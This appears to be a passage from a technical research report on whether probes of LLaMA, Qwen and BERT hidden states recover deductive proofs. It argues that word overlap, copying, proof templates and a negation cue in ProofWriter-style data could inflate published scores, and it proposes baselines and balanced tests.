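The study scores each probe by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 real probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 with LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B, so position doesn't explain their success.

### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, which returns the label a word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. Choosing a probe for high selectivity therefore means choosing one that is bad at memorizing, and they see no reason to penalize memorization when much of knowing a language depends on it. This objection is weaker for proofs. A word's part of speech is mostly stable, but "Erin is cold" may be essential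 in one theory and irrelevant in the next, so a probe that relies on memory isn't doing what the task is meant to test.

Their second objection applies to probing as a whole. A network computes its hidden states from the text, so the states cannot contain more information about a label than the text does:

I(*T*; *R*) ≤ I(*T*; *S*)

Here *T* is the label, *R* the hidden states, *S* the text, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If no two texts produce the same hidden states, the two sides are equal. A researcher would then learn only about the text from a perfect probe, not about the network.

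On deduction problems, a sufficiently powerful probe could recover a valid proof from any network that preserves the prompt, even a random one. Networks differ in how easily a limited probe can extract the proof. Pimentel and colleagues call this "ease of extraction" and argue that the field needs a rigorous definition of it.

In place of random labels, they propose comparing the hidden states with a reduced version, *c*(*R*), from which they have removed some of the information:

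gain = H(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − H(*T* | *R*)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits. In one test, the label was a word's grammatical relation to another word, and the reduced version kept only the identities of the words. For English, the initial uncertainty was 4.48 bits. Word identity reduced it to 1.00 bit and the hidden states of multilingual BERT reduced it to 0.45, a difference of 0.55 bits, or 12 percent of the initial uncertainty. Among the eleven languages compared, English had the largest gain over word identity.

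*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. It prompts the language model itself to supply the label. This method reached 74.5 percent accuracy on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same study suggested the opposite. The underlying network can evidently help to learn arbitrary labels, so a high control score doesn't always mean that the probe itself learned them.

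*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that needs many examples or parameters gets a worse score even if it ends up accurate. The method also removes the need to adjust the probe's size until it becomes selective.

Selectivity is still worth reporting for any probe larger than a linear one. But it does not account for shared words, because a control task assigns random labels to words or statements one at a time, and overlap is a relation between two statements.

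### How shared words reveal a proof

In the one-step problem, "Erin is rough" follows from "Erin is cold" and "If someone is cold then they are rough". The fact shares its subject, "Erin", with the query, and the rule shares its predicate, "rough". Any proof that applies one general rule to one fact about the same individual has this overlap. A procedure that marks every statement containing a content word from the query therefore finds the whole tree. If the other statements in the theory are about other people and attributes, it marks nothing else, and its F1 is 1.

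Now add "Erin is kind" and "If someone is young then they are rough". Both share a word with the query, but neither belongs to the proof. The procedure marks four statements, two of them correctly:

precision = 2/4 = 0.5, recall = 2/2 = 1, F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

With *m* competing statements of this kind, the general formula is:

F1 = 4 / (4 + *m*)

Only competing distractors make a theory harder. Six of them bring F1 down to 0.40, while a theory with 20 statements about Bob and Charlie that never mention "rough" is as easy as one with no distractors.

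The two-rule Erin proof is harder for this procedure. The query "Erin is white" shares "Erin" with the fact and "white" with the second rule, but it shares no content word with the first rule, "If someone is cold then they are rough". Direct matching therefore finds two of the three statements, for a recall of 0.67 and, if it selects no other statements, an F1 of 0.80.

Following shared words from statement to statement finds all three. "White" in the query leads to the second rule, which mentions "rough". "Rough" leads to the first rule, which mentions "cold", and "cold" leads to the fact. The number of links from the query also gives their order by height, in reverse, since the second rule is one link away, the first rule two and the fact three.

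Like a real proof search, this procedure works backward from the query. A proof search also has to check which side of a rule is the condition, whether all the rule's conditions hold, and whether they hold for the right individual. The two methods can give different results only if the theory contains statements whose words match but that fail one of these checks, such as a rule that runs in the wrong direction.

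### What this implies for the published scores

Neither Hou and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues measured how much of their scores could be due to word overlap. The calculations below are this report's own analysis, based on their published set-ups.

One of the ProofWriter theories that Zhong and colleagues print has nine rules and 14 facts about four people. The query "Fiona is green" has a one-step proof that uses "Fiona is cold" and "If someone is cold then they are green". Matching any content word from the query marks ten statements: both facts about Fiona, two facts about other green people, and six rules that mention "green". A stricter matcher that accepts only facts about Fiona and rules that conclude "green" would mark four statements, which are "Fiona is cold", "Fiona is kind", and two rules.

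| Matcher | Marked | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1, "used" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any shared word | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Right subject or right conclusion | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The random LLaMA in the study by Hou and colleagues had a macro F1 of 0.48 on problems with 24 statements, which is about the size of this one. If we measure the two matchers against that baseline in the same way as the study's probing scores, the first gets 13 and the second gets 63. LLaMA's attention scored 9 with four solved examples in the prompt and 17 after fine-tuning.

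This compares one problem with an average over many, so the exact figures are only a rough guide. Still, selection scores of 9 and 17 are low enough that even crude word matching could produce them. Word overlap would also explain why selection scores levelled off by layer 2 and why they fell as theories grew, since longer theories usually contain more competing statements. However, a model that reasoned correctly might also struggle with longer theories, so neither pattern is conclusive.

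Zhong and colleagues append each statement to the full theory without showing the query, so their probes cannot use word overlap with the query. The probes could still separate given facts from conclusions by detecting that the model has read the same sentence twice, because a given fact such as "Fiona is cold" appears word for word in the theory and a derived statement such as "Fiona is young" does not. The baseline without the theory cannot test for this, because the statement then has no earlier copy. The bag-of-words baseline cannot test for it either, because its features do not compare the statement with the theory's sentences.

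Zhong and colleagues score depth by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a copy detector gives depth 0 to every statement that appears in the theory and ties all the others at a greater depth. On three of the proofs discussed so far, it would score as follows:

| Query | Statements in order of depth | Spearman correlation |
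|---|---|---|
| Erin is rough | cold, rough | 1.00 |
| Erin is white | cold, rough, white | 0.87 |
| Fiona is nice | cold, green, young, smart, red, nice | 0.65 |

The detector would do worse on proofs that introduce a given fact late, because Zhong and colleagues count depth back from the conclusion, so such a fact is not at depth 0. The detector also can't order the derived statements among themselves. In one worked example, the depth probe ordered the statements almost perfectly at layer 22 of Qwen3-14B, so copying is unlikely to explain all of the probe's success.

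A third kind of matching can inflate scores for edges. Two statements about Fiona probably have an edge between them if some rule in the theory mentions both of their attributes. For the proof that Fiona is nice, linking every such pair produces ten edges, including all seven correct ones. The precision is 0.70, the recall is 1, and the F1 is 0.82, compared with an F1 of 0.64 for linking every possible pair.

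One of the three false pairs, "green" with "red", joins two conditions of the same rule. The other two, "smart" with "cold" and "nice" with "smart", come from rules that the proof doesn't use. The probe for edges ignores their direction, so it doesn't need to distinguish conditions from conclusions. Zhong and colleagues derive the direction from predicted depth when they reconstruct the full graph, which is a stricter test provided that the depth prediction doesn't rely on copying.

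### Adding the missing baselines

An overlap scorer would turn these calculations into a proper baseline. For each statement, it would record whether the subject matches the query's, whether the predicate does, and how many links of shared words separate the statement from the query. For each pair of statements, it would count the rules that mention the attributes of both. A probe of the same type as the main one would then predict the gold proof from these few numbers. It must have the same training problems, test problems and scoring as the main probe, since a hand-written matcher could score lower simply because it wasn't trained.

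A copy detector needs only one number, which is 1 if the statement appears verbatim in the theory and 0 otherwise. Because this number is 0 for every derived statement, it can't distinguish their depths. Researchers should therefore also report a depth probe's score on the derived statements alone.

The gain that Pimentel and colleagues define suits this comparison. If *c*(*R*) contains only the overlap and copying features, the gain is the information about the proof that the hidden states provide beyond those features. Alternatively, a researcher could adapt the within-position control by shuffling the "used" labels only among statements with the same overlap pattern. A probe that relied on overlap alone would do equally well before and after the shuffle.

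Using regression to subtract the effect of overlap from the hidden states fails when overlap and proof membership coincide. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of problem in a probe that distinguished three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B with 100 percent accuracy. Each type came from a different dataset. Removing the dataset's identity, the number of answer options and the response length from the hidden states reduced accuracy to 33.5 percent, where chance is 33.3.

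Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only the format, but their data can't show whether it had also detected reasoning. The labels for dataset and type of reasoning were identical, so removing one necessarily removed the other, whether or not the model represented reasoning. A one-rule problem without competing statements has the same defect, because the statements that share words with the query are exactly those in the proof.

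The remedy is to score cases where a statement is used in the proof or shares a word with the query, but not both. In the two-rule Erin proof, the first rule is used but shares no word with the query, and "Erin is kind" shares a word but is not used. A probe that ranks the rule above "Erin is kind" has detected something other than direct overlap. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar separation to a model choosing between "walk" and "drive". When only "walk" appeared in the nearby text, the method for reading the model's internal state returned "walk" in 12 of 13 cases. The study treats such cases as individually uninterpretable and relies on the 81 percent of cases in which both words appeared nearby.

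### Changing the words

Another approach is to rewrite the problems so that matching no longer works. Synonyms do this most directly:

- Fact: Erin is chilly.
- Rule: If someone is cold then they are rough.
- Query: Erin is coarse.

The rule now shares no content word with either the fact or the query, but the proof is the same for anyone who accepts the synonyms. "Erin" still links the fact to the query, because a name has no synonym, so the problem needs several facts about Erin to make that link uninformative. The hidden states for "chilly" and "cold" may also be similar, so the overlap scorer should have a version that compares meanings through sentence embeddings, as *Structured but Silent* does. The researcher also has to check that the model still answers correctly, since a lower recovery score could mean only that the model missed a synonym.

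Paraphrases are more natural but less reliable at removing shared words. The ParaRules passage about Alan calls him "on the young side, but rough", which keeps both attribute words. A researcher therefore has to measure the overlap that remains after paraphrasing.

Related sentences still share words when the words are invented, as in PrOntoQA, because each invented word recurs in every sentence about its category. Since these words have no meaning outside the problem, repetition is the main clue to which sentences belong together. Giving each category a second invented name would break up the repetition, but defining that name would add a premise and a step to the proof.

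In *FaiRR*, Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022) measured how unfamiliar words affect systems that write out proofs. For each theory of depth up to 3, they made five versions with new names, five with new attributes and five with both. They compared the step-by-step version of ProofWriter with their own system, FaiRR, which uses separate transformers to choose a rule, choose the facts and write the conclusion. Both systems were trained on the original vocabulary. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of correct proofs.

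| Words replaced | ProofWriter system | FaiRR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 / 99.7 | 99.2 / 98.8 |
| Names | 89.6 / 88.4 | 96.8 / 95.9 |
| Attributes | 97.8 / 97.4 | 96.7 / 95.6 |
| Both | 94.8 / 93.4 | 95.4 / 94.3 |

The drop was larger on longer proofs than on average. With new names, the ProofWriter system got 67.8 percent of depth-3 proofs right, compared with 99.1 percent on the original problems. It evidently relied on particular names, which is surprising because the choice of name doesn't affect the proof. Accuracy was higher on average when both names and attributes were replaced than when only names were, and Sanyal and colleagues don't explain why.

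Each replacement is made throughout a theory. If "Charlie" becomes "Paul" in the facts, it also becomes "Paul" in the query, so the two still share words wherever they did before. The experiment shows that a system may depend on familiar vocabulary, but it can't show whether the system depends on matching words. The same is probably true of the test in which Tafjord and colleagues applied their trained system to theories about birds and electrical circuits. Both studies score proofs that a system writes, and neither examines the model's internal computation.

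A smaller experiment by Sanyal and colleagues illustrates how a system can select the right statements and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. They took theories on which the ProofWriter system had failed, deleted everything irrelevant, and then restored the deleted sentences a few at a time. Given only "Chris is blue" and a rule that blue people are quiet, the system correctly generated the conclusion that Chris is quiet. When they added "Steve is blue", it selected the same fact and rule, neither of which mentions Dave, but generated the conclusion that Dave is quiet. This proof would receive a perfect score if it were scored only on which statements the system selected.

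The most informative experiment for a probe of internal reasoning would test it on three versions of the same problems: the original, one with consistent new words, and one with synonyms. A drop in the probe's score on the second version would suggest memorized vocabulary. If the score held steady on the second version but fell on the third, while the model's answers stayed correct, shared words would be the likely cause. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues ran this comparison. Its limitation is that all three versions would keep the original sentence patterns and proof shapes, which a probe can learn even when every word is new.

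## Testing for fixed proof templates and label cues

Proof templates are the proof shapes and sentence patterns that a generator repeats across problems. A probe that has learned them can predict the structure of a new proof without detecting any inference by the language model. A label cue is a surface feature that usually appears with one answer, such as the word "not" in the query. The language model can use the cue to answer correctly without deriving anything, in which case a probe has no reasoning to find.

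### Telling facts from rules

On the one-rule ProofWriter proofs that Hou and colleagues kept, their height classifier only has to tell facts from rules. ProofWriter's wording and sentence order make this easy. In the theory about Fiona that Zhong and colleagues print, all 14 facts come before the nine rules. Each fact has three words and begins with a person's name. The rules all have at least four words, and none begins with a name. The word "If" is a less reliable cue, because only four of the rules begin with it. Others read "Nice people are smart" or "All smart people are red." Shuffling the sentences removes the position cue but not the length and name cues.

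The classifier receives attention weights instead of words, but the weights can carry the same information. For example, averaging over a statement's tokens gives longer statements lower values, and a trained model may attend differently to names than to conditions.

The random-model baseline doesn't correct for this. On problems with four or more statements, the random LLaMA had a height F1 between 44 and 55, about the same as guessing between two heights. Its averaged attention evidently contains little information about sentence type, so subtracting its score removes little of that effect from the trained model's score. A probe that recognised only sentence type would have an F1 and a normalised score of 100. LLaMA's normalised scores on these problems range from 78 to 96.

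When there were only two statements, a fact and a rule, the classifier scored an F1 of 100 on the random model. An untrained network has learned nothing about rules, so the classifier must have relied on wording or layout, perhaps because the two sentences always came in the same order. The normalised score is undefined here (0 divided by 0), although Hou and colleagues list it as 100.

Height score and accuracy have a correlation of 0.71, which is some evidence that the classifier detects more than sentence type. There is no obvious reason why sentence type would be easier to detect in samples that LLaMA answers well. Theory length does not explain the correlation well, because accuracy falls steadily from 95 to 86 percent as theories grow from 4 to 24 statements, while the height score falls only until 12 statements and then recovers slightly.

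Proofs with two rules allow a better test. In the Erin problem, sentence type identifies the fact but not which rule comes first. A probe that used sentence type to find the fact and guessed the order of the rules would average an F1 of 1 for height 0 and 0.5 for each of the other two heights, which gives a macro F1 of 0.67. A study of such proofs should therefore report how often the probe orders the two rules correctly, where guessing gives 50 percent.

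### Predicting edges from depth alone

Zhong and colleagues probe hidden states for depth and for edges, which overlap heavily. They count how many pairs of statements in their ProofWriter test set have each depth gap, the difference in depth between the two statements.

| Depth gap | Pairs | Pairs with an edge | Share with an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,026 | 5,425 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 4,816 | 518 | 10.8% |
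| 3 | 3,575 | 365 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 2,342 | 202 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 1,145 | 88 | 7.7% |

There are 6,598 edges in total. Suppose a procedure knows the gold depths and nothing else, and draws an edge between every two statements one level apart:

precision = 5,425 / 6,026 = 0.90

recall = 5,425 / 6,598 = 0.82

F1 = 0.86

Drawing an edge between every pair in the table would give an F1 of only 0.54. Pairs at the same depth don't matter here, because an edge always leads to a greater depth.

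The overlap arises because Zhong and colleagues define a statement's depth by its longest path to the conclusion, so every statement except the conclusion has an edge to a statement exactly one level deeper. In the proof that Fiona is nice, the depth-only procedure finds five of the seven edges and adds no false ones, for an F1 of 0.83. It misses the edges from "green" to "smart" and from "green" to "nice" because they skip levels.

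The 0.86 figure pools all pairs, so large graphs count for more. Zhong and colleagues instead average the F1 scores of individual graphs, which could give a higher or lower figure. The calculation also assumes that depth is known perfectly. A probe that recovered depth perfectly would already have recovered a real part of the proof, but the edges it predicted would add little evidence beyond its depth score.

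Their edge probe could predict edges from depth in this way, because it compares two hidden states by their difference. If some direction in the hidden states encodes depth, the difference along that direction is the depth gap, and a small gap usually means an edge. Zhong and colleagues also add structure when they reconstruct the full graph, because they give every statement except the predicted conclusion at least one outgoing edge, as in every gold graph.

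The right test is to score the edge probe separately for each depth gap, because depth can't help distinguish pairs with the same gap. Zhong and colleagues did this using average precision, on which random guessing scores roughly the share of pairs that have an edge. They then rescaled each gap's scores so that the worst layer was 0 and the best was 1. The resulting plot shows which layers are best for each gap, but not whether the probe beat guessing by much, since a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 would look the same as a rise from 0.10 to 0.90. The unscaled scores for gaps of two or more, where only 1,173 of 11,878 pairs have an edge, would be far more informative than the overall F1.

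### Chains in PrOntoQA and repeated combinations in ProofWriter

The depth-only procedure is always right on the original PrOntoQA, with an F1 of 1, because every proof is a single chain whose edges join exactly those statements that are one level apart. If all the problems have five hops, the probe can also learn that each proof has six statements, one at each height. When the sentences are in the published order, their positions then give the probe the rest of the information it needs to reconstruct the proof.

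Shuffling the sentences removes the cue to where each one goes in the proof tree, but the tree's shape is still known. The starting fact is also still easy to identify because it is about a named individual, whereas the five rules can be ordered in 120 ways. Once the statements that belong to the tree are known, the order of the rules is therefore the only part worth scoring.

ProofWriter's proofs branch, but they also repeat the same patterns. For each depth-5 question, Juran and colleagues counted which kinds of rule application are mandatory and how often each kind occurs. They found only 42 different combinations across the questions. Splitting the data by theory prevents the same text from appearing in both the training and test sets, but the same combinations can still appear in both. If the test theories are chosen at random, most of the combinations will probably also be in the probe's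 training data.

### The word "not" in the query

Juran and colleagues also found a strong label cue in ProofWriter. They considered test questions whose answer is provably true or provably false, and called the false ones contradictions. The query contains a negation in 96 percent of the contradictions but in only 7 percent of the true cases. Answering "contradiction" exactly when the query is negated therefore scores:

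(0.96 + 0.93) / 2 = 0.945

The cue arises because the generator makes these false queries by negating proved facts. Most proved facts are positive, so most of these queries contain a negation. In the closed-world data, queries about unprovable facts offset the cue, because their negated versions count as true. A study of proof recovery should keep only provable questions, but this removes the queries that offset the cue.

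High accuracy on such questions is therefore weak evidence of deduction. Given four solved examples, LLaMA scored 86 to 95 percent on one-rule problems with at least four statements, which is about what using the cue alone would give if the sample had the same imbalance. The cue alone would not explain the fine-tuned version's 100 percent.

Negation can also correlate with proof depth. Juran and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on two sets of problems whose proofs were equally long but had different numbers of mandatory steps. The set with more mandatory steps appeared to work better, by 11 points on one set of modal logic problems, but its deeper proofs ended more often in a negated contradiction. Once both sets had balanced negation, none of the eight tests showed a clear difference in accuracy on true and false questions. A probe for depth could likewise score well by detecting negation,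 so researchers should check whether negation predicts depth in their data.

### A model that learned its generator's statistics

The classic demonstration that a model can exploit such regularities concerns BERT. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, defined a class of problems called SimpleLogic. One problem includes these statements among many others:

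- Fact: Alice is lonely.
- Rules: If lonely, then tame. If tame, then friendly. If friendly, then dull.
- Query: Alice is dull.

Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150. Rules have one to three conditions, and a problem can have up to four times as many rules as adjectives. The problems contain no negation, and a query is false if the theory doesn't prove it. Proof depth goes up to 6.

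Zhang and colleagues wrote two samplers to generate SimpleLogic problems. Sampling uniformly from all possible problems would be useless, because over 99.99 percent of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Rule-Priority picks facts and rules at random, then works out what follows. Label-Priority randomly assigns each adjective true or false, then picks facts and rules consistent with that assignment. Either sampler can produce any SimpleLogic problem. Each supplied 560,000 problems, spread evenly over the seven depths.

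The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent. In the last two rows, BERT trained on data from both samplers. The modified Label-Priority sampler tends to produce more alternative proofs.

| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
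| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Modified Label-Priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The logic is the same in every row, so a model that had learned it should do about equally well throughout. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. The second row also fits a milder reading, that BERT may have learned to take a few steps correctly and relied on statistics for longer proofs.

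One of these statistics is the number of rules. Adding a rule to a SimpleLogic problem can never make a provable query unprovable, so problems with more rules are more often true. In the Rule-Priority data, 49.9 percent of problems with 38 rules are true, compared with 92.7 percent of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues removed this cue for problems with up to 80 rules, about 90 percent of the data, by discarding surplus true or false examples. The results at depth 6 were:

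| Training data | Rule-Priority test | Balanced test | Label-Priority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced Rule-Priority | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The first model did worse on balanced problems, which shows that it was using the number of rules to predict labels. Training on balanced problems improved accuracy on the other sampler's problems, but only to 68.1 percent, so other cues must remain.

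Removing all of them is impractical. If a share *p* of the problems with some feature have the same label, balancing that group without shrinking it means generating *k* times as many problems:

*k* = 1 / (2 × (1 − *p*))

Among Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8 percent are true, and *k* is about 5.5. Restricting these problems to a narrow range of average fact and rule length raises the share to 97.5 percent and *k* to 20. Also requiring exactly 58 rules raises the share to 99.1 percent and *k* to about 56.

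The number of rules is less of a problem in RuleTaker because its generator takes equal numbers of true and false queries from each theory, so no property of the theory alone can predict the answer. Filtering the questions can upset this balance, and the balance should be checked after filtering.

### A network built to deduce

BERT failed despite having enough capacity for the task. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a 12-layer BERT by hand so that it performs forward chaining, the repeated rule application that RuleTaker's generator also uses. This version solved every problem up to depth 10.

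The first layer stores each rule in four slots, three for conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a code for its adjective and a truth value. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true. In each of the next ten layers, every condition attends to conclusions with the same code and copies their truth value. If the three copied values are *a*, *b* and *c*, the feed-forward part sets the rule's conclusion to:

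10 × [max(0, *a* + *b* + *c* − 2.3) − max(0, *a* + *b* + *c* − 2.4)]

A true condition has an input value of at least 0.8, and a false one has a value of at most 0.2. Three true conditions therefore sum to at least 2.4, which produces an output of exactly 1. If any condition is false, the sum is at most 2.2, and the output is 0. The last layer reads the query's value.

This network could serve as a positive control for a probe, because researchers know in advance what it computes. On a SimpleLogic version of the Erin problem, "rough" would become true in one layer and "white" in the next, so a probe for intermediate conclusions should find them there. The attention weights would also show the link between the two rules, because the condition "rough" in the second rule attends to the conclusion of the first. But the query would attend only to the rule that concludes "white", so a probe restricted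 to the query's attention, like the one Hou and colleagues used for LLaMA, would probably miss the fact and the first rule even though the network computes the whole chain.

A working probe could still score low on this network, because forward chaining derives everything that follows from the theory and doesn't mark which derivations belong to the gold proof. The hand-set weights are also much tidier than those of a trained model, so a probe that passes this test could still fail on LLaMA.

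The BERT trained on Rule-Priority data would be a useful comparison. It has the same architecture and correctly answers 95.5 percent of depth-6 problems from its own sampler, but it fails on those from the other sampler. If a probe recovered the deep proofs equally well from both networks, it would probably be detecting structure in the prompt.

### Later tests on larger models

In 2026, Juran and colleagues also found weak transfer between generators in larger models, although they tested answers rather than probes. They trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B, each on 3,000 problems from a single dataset, and tested each copy on several datasets. The table gives the percentage of provably true or false queries that each copy classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

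| Training data | FLD×2 | ProverQA | FOLIO | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD×2 | 82 | 64 | 61 | 91 |
| ProverQA | 62 | 80 | 63 | 93 |
| ProofWriter | 66 | 60 | 58 | 99 |

Each copy does much better on its own dataset than on FOLIO or the other generated sets, with the apparent exception of ProofWriter. Even a score of 93 percent on ProofWriter doesn't show transfer, because relying on the negation cue alone would give 94.5 percent.

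The cue also affected comparisons between two training sets in models of up to 8 billion parameters. One set was a mixture of problem types defined partly by mandatory steps, and the other imitated the way FLD×2 generates its data. The table shows how many percentage points higher models scored on ProofWriter when trained on the first set rather than the second.

| Model | 378 problems where the cue is right | 22 problems where the cue is wrong |
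|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −8 | +17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1 | −3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −12 | +5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5 | +10 |

The FLD×2-style data gave better results overall at every model size, but worse results in three of the four models on problems where the cue misleads. There were only 22 such problems, so these differences are rough estimates. Transfer improved with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, accuracy for the mixture rose from 65 to 75 percent on FLD×2 and from 68 to 86 percent on FOLIO.

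Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on freshly generated problems with invented words, and made them harder only after the model reached 98 percent accuracy. After training, the model scored 57.1 percent on their extended PrOntoQA, 60.0 on RuleTaker and 67.9 on closed-world ProofWriter, where guessing scores about 50. Part of this drop comes from a change of task, because the model was trained to give the next step of a proof but tested on whether the query was true. Still, PrOntoQA's chains closely resemble the training problems. Increasing the difficulty gradually, instead of using the full range from the start, added 12.8 points on closed-world ProofWriter but only 1.2 on RuleTaker, even though the two datasets have almost the same design. Each result comes from a single training run.

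### Removing templates and cues from the test

A template baseline measures how well a probe can score on a given dataset from these regularities alone. It is the same type of probe as the main one, but its only inputs are each statement's first word, length and position, and whether the query is negated. For proof edges, the baseline uses the depth gap between the two statements. If probes on hidden states or attention weights do no better than these baselines, their recovery score is not evidence of deduction.

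Holding out proof shapes tests whether a probe works on templates it has not seen. A researcher might train the probe on chains and on proofs with one join (a step that combines two derived branches), then test it on proofs with two or three joins. Existing datasets may have too few examples of the rarer shapes. The program that Juran and colleagues wrote can generate problems with a requested longest chain and number of joins. In each of five logics, it produced all 140 combinations of answer, chain length and joins that they wanted, while ordinary generation produced 78 to 88.

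A stricter version of this test trains the probe on problems from one generator and tests it on problems from another, leaving the language model unchanged. Rule-Priority and Label-Priority suit this test especially well because they share their vocabulary, sentence patterns and logic. A drop between ProofWriter and PrOntoQA is harder to interpret, since the model may represent the same inference differently when the wording changes. As with synonyms, a low recovery score counts against the probe only if the model answers the new problems correctly.

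Mixing generators within one dataset can create a new cue. When Juran and colleagues took provable problems from one generator and unprovable ones from another, the style of the text revealed the label. Accuracy on FLD×2 was 32 percent, compared with 60 percent when both kinds of problem came from the same generator. Each generator therefore has to supply every label, depth and proof shape in similar proportions.

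Besides shuffling the sentences, the researcher should show the model each problem in several orders. Each statement's predicted height should stay the same when its position changes. The model's accuracy may also depend on the order, so the researcher should check it for each order.

Balancing negation means keeping equal numbers of negated and plain queries for each answer and depth. In ProofWriter, the negation cue is right 94.5 percent of the time, which gives a *k* of about 9. Balancing would therefore keep roughly one provable question in nine, and the dataset is large enough for this. Balancing the test set matters more than balancing the training set. When Juran and colleagues balanced negation in the FLD×2-style training data, the model's ProofWriter score fell only from 93.5 to 93.0 percent. Studies that can't balance the test set should report one score for questions where the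 cue is right and another for questions where it is wrong.

The released problems have been public for years, so a language model may have seen them in training along with their answers and proofs. A probe might then detect a memorised proof. To test for this, researchers can generate new problems with the same program and compare recovery scores on old and new problems matched for depth, length and vocabulary. If the scores are similar, memorisation of individual problems doesn't explain them, but the model may still have memorised the shape of the proofs, because the new problems use the same templates.

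## Designing distractors that separate deduction from matching

If a theory contained only the three statements in Erin's proof, a probe could select the right ones by marking everything. Adding distractors prevents this, but if they are all about other people and attributes, a probe can still find the proof by topic alone. A selection score is evidence of deduction only if a procedure that matches words would select some of the distractors and one that reasons correctly would not.

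### Why selection scores fall as theories grow

Hou and colleagues made the main measurement by probing LLaMA's attention on one-rule ProofWriter problems of different sizes. If the rule has a single condition, the proof uses two statements, so a theory of four statements has two distractors and a theory of 24 has 22. The table gives, in percent, LLaMA's accuracy with four solved examples, the normalised selection scores, and the F1 of the random model used as the baseline for those scores.

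| Statements | Accuracy, four examples | Selection, four examples | Selection, fine-tuned | F1, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 62.4 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 40.1 | 63.3 |
| 12 | 90.5 | 26.2 | 32.7 | 51.6 |
| 16 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 21.1 | 49.8 |
| 20 | 88.4 | 11.1 | 15.8 | 47.4 |
| 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 17.3 | 48.4 |

The fine-tuned model answered every question correctly at every size, yet its selection score fell by 31 points, or almost two-thirds. The version with four examples lost 35 points on the selection score and 9 points of accuracy. Hou and colleagues take its steeper fall as a sign that it reasons less robustly. But the two scores fell by similar amounts even though only one version became less accurate, so something other than lost accuracy must be lowering them.

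Part of the fall is arithmetic. Used statements become rarer as the theory grows, and this class imbalance changes most scores even if the probe is as good as before. Take a classifier that correctly labels 80 percent of used statements and 90 percent of unused ones, whatever the size of the theory:

| Measure | 2 used of 4 | 2 used of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.42 |
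| F1, "used" | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Macro F1 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Chance of ranking a used statement above an unused one | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Average precision is the mean of the precision values measured as the researcher lowers the threshold for marking a statement as used, until the probe has found every used statement. Here it falls by more than half, while accuracy rises slightly. Only the last measure, which counts ties as half, stays the same.

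The published F1 values allow a rough estimate of how much imbalance contributed. With four solved examples and four statements, the F1 was 79.2, as it would be for a classifier that labelled about 79 percent of each class correctly. With the same error rates on 24 statements, that classifier would have an F1 of 63.2 and a normalised score of 29. The actual normalised score was 9.4, so imbalance could explain a little under half of the fall. The estimate holds error rates fixed, but a nearest-neighbour classifier's error rates change as one class becomes rare, because most of any statement's neighbours are then "unused".

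The baseline also changes with the number of statements. With 20 or 24 statements, a classifier that labels everything "unused" has a macro F1 of 47.4 or 47.8, almost the same as the random model's score. With four statements it would get 33, far below the random model's 62.4. The normalised scores in the top and bottom rows of the first table therefore measure improvement over very different baselines.

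One possible cause of the rest of the fall, among several, is that the probe averages the attention of 32 heads, and some of them may attend unevenly for reasons unrelated to the proof. Each added distractor is then another chance for a high value that hides the signal. Averaging in heads that attend evenly would not cause the fall. If one head put 60 percent of its attention on a used statement and the other 31 spread theirs evenly over the theory, that statement's average would exceed the others' by 6 percent with four statements and by 45 percent with 24. If the uneven heads are the cause, a probe that reads the heads separately should lose much less.

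LLaMA may also derive every conclusion it can, as the BERT with hand-set weights does, and so attend to many statements outside the gold proof. A low selection score would then accurately reflect what the model does.

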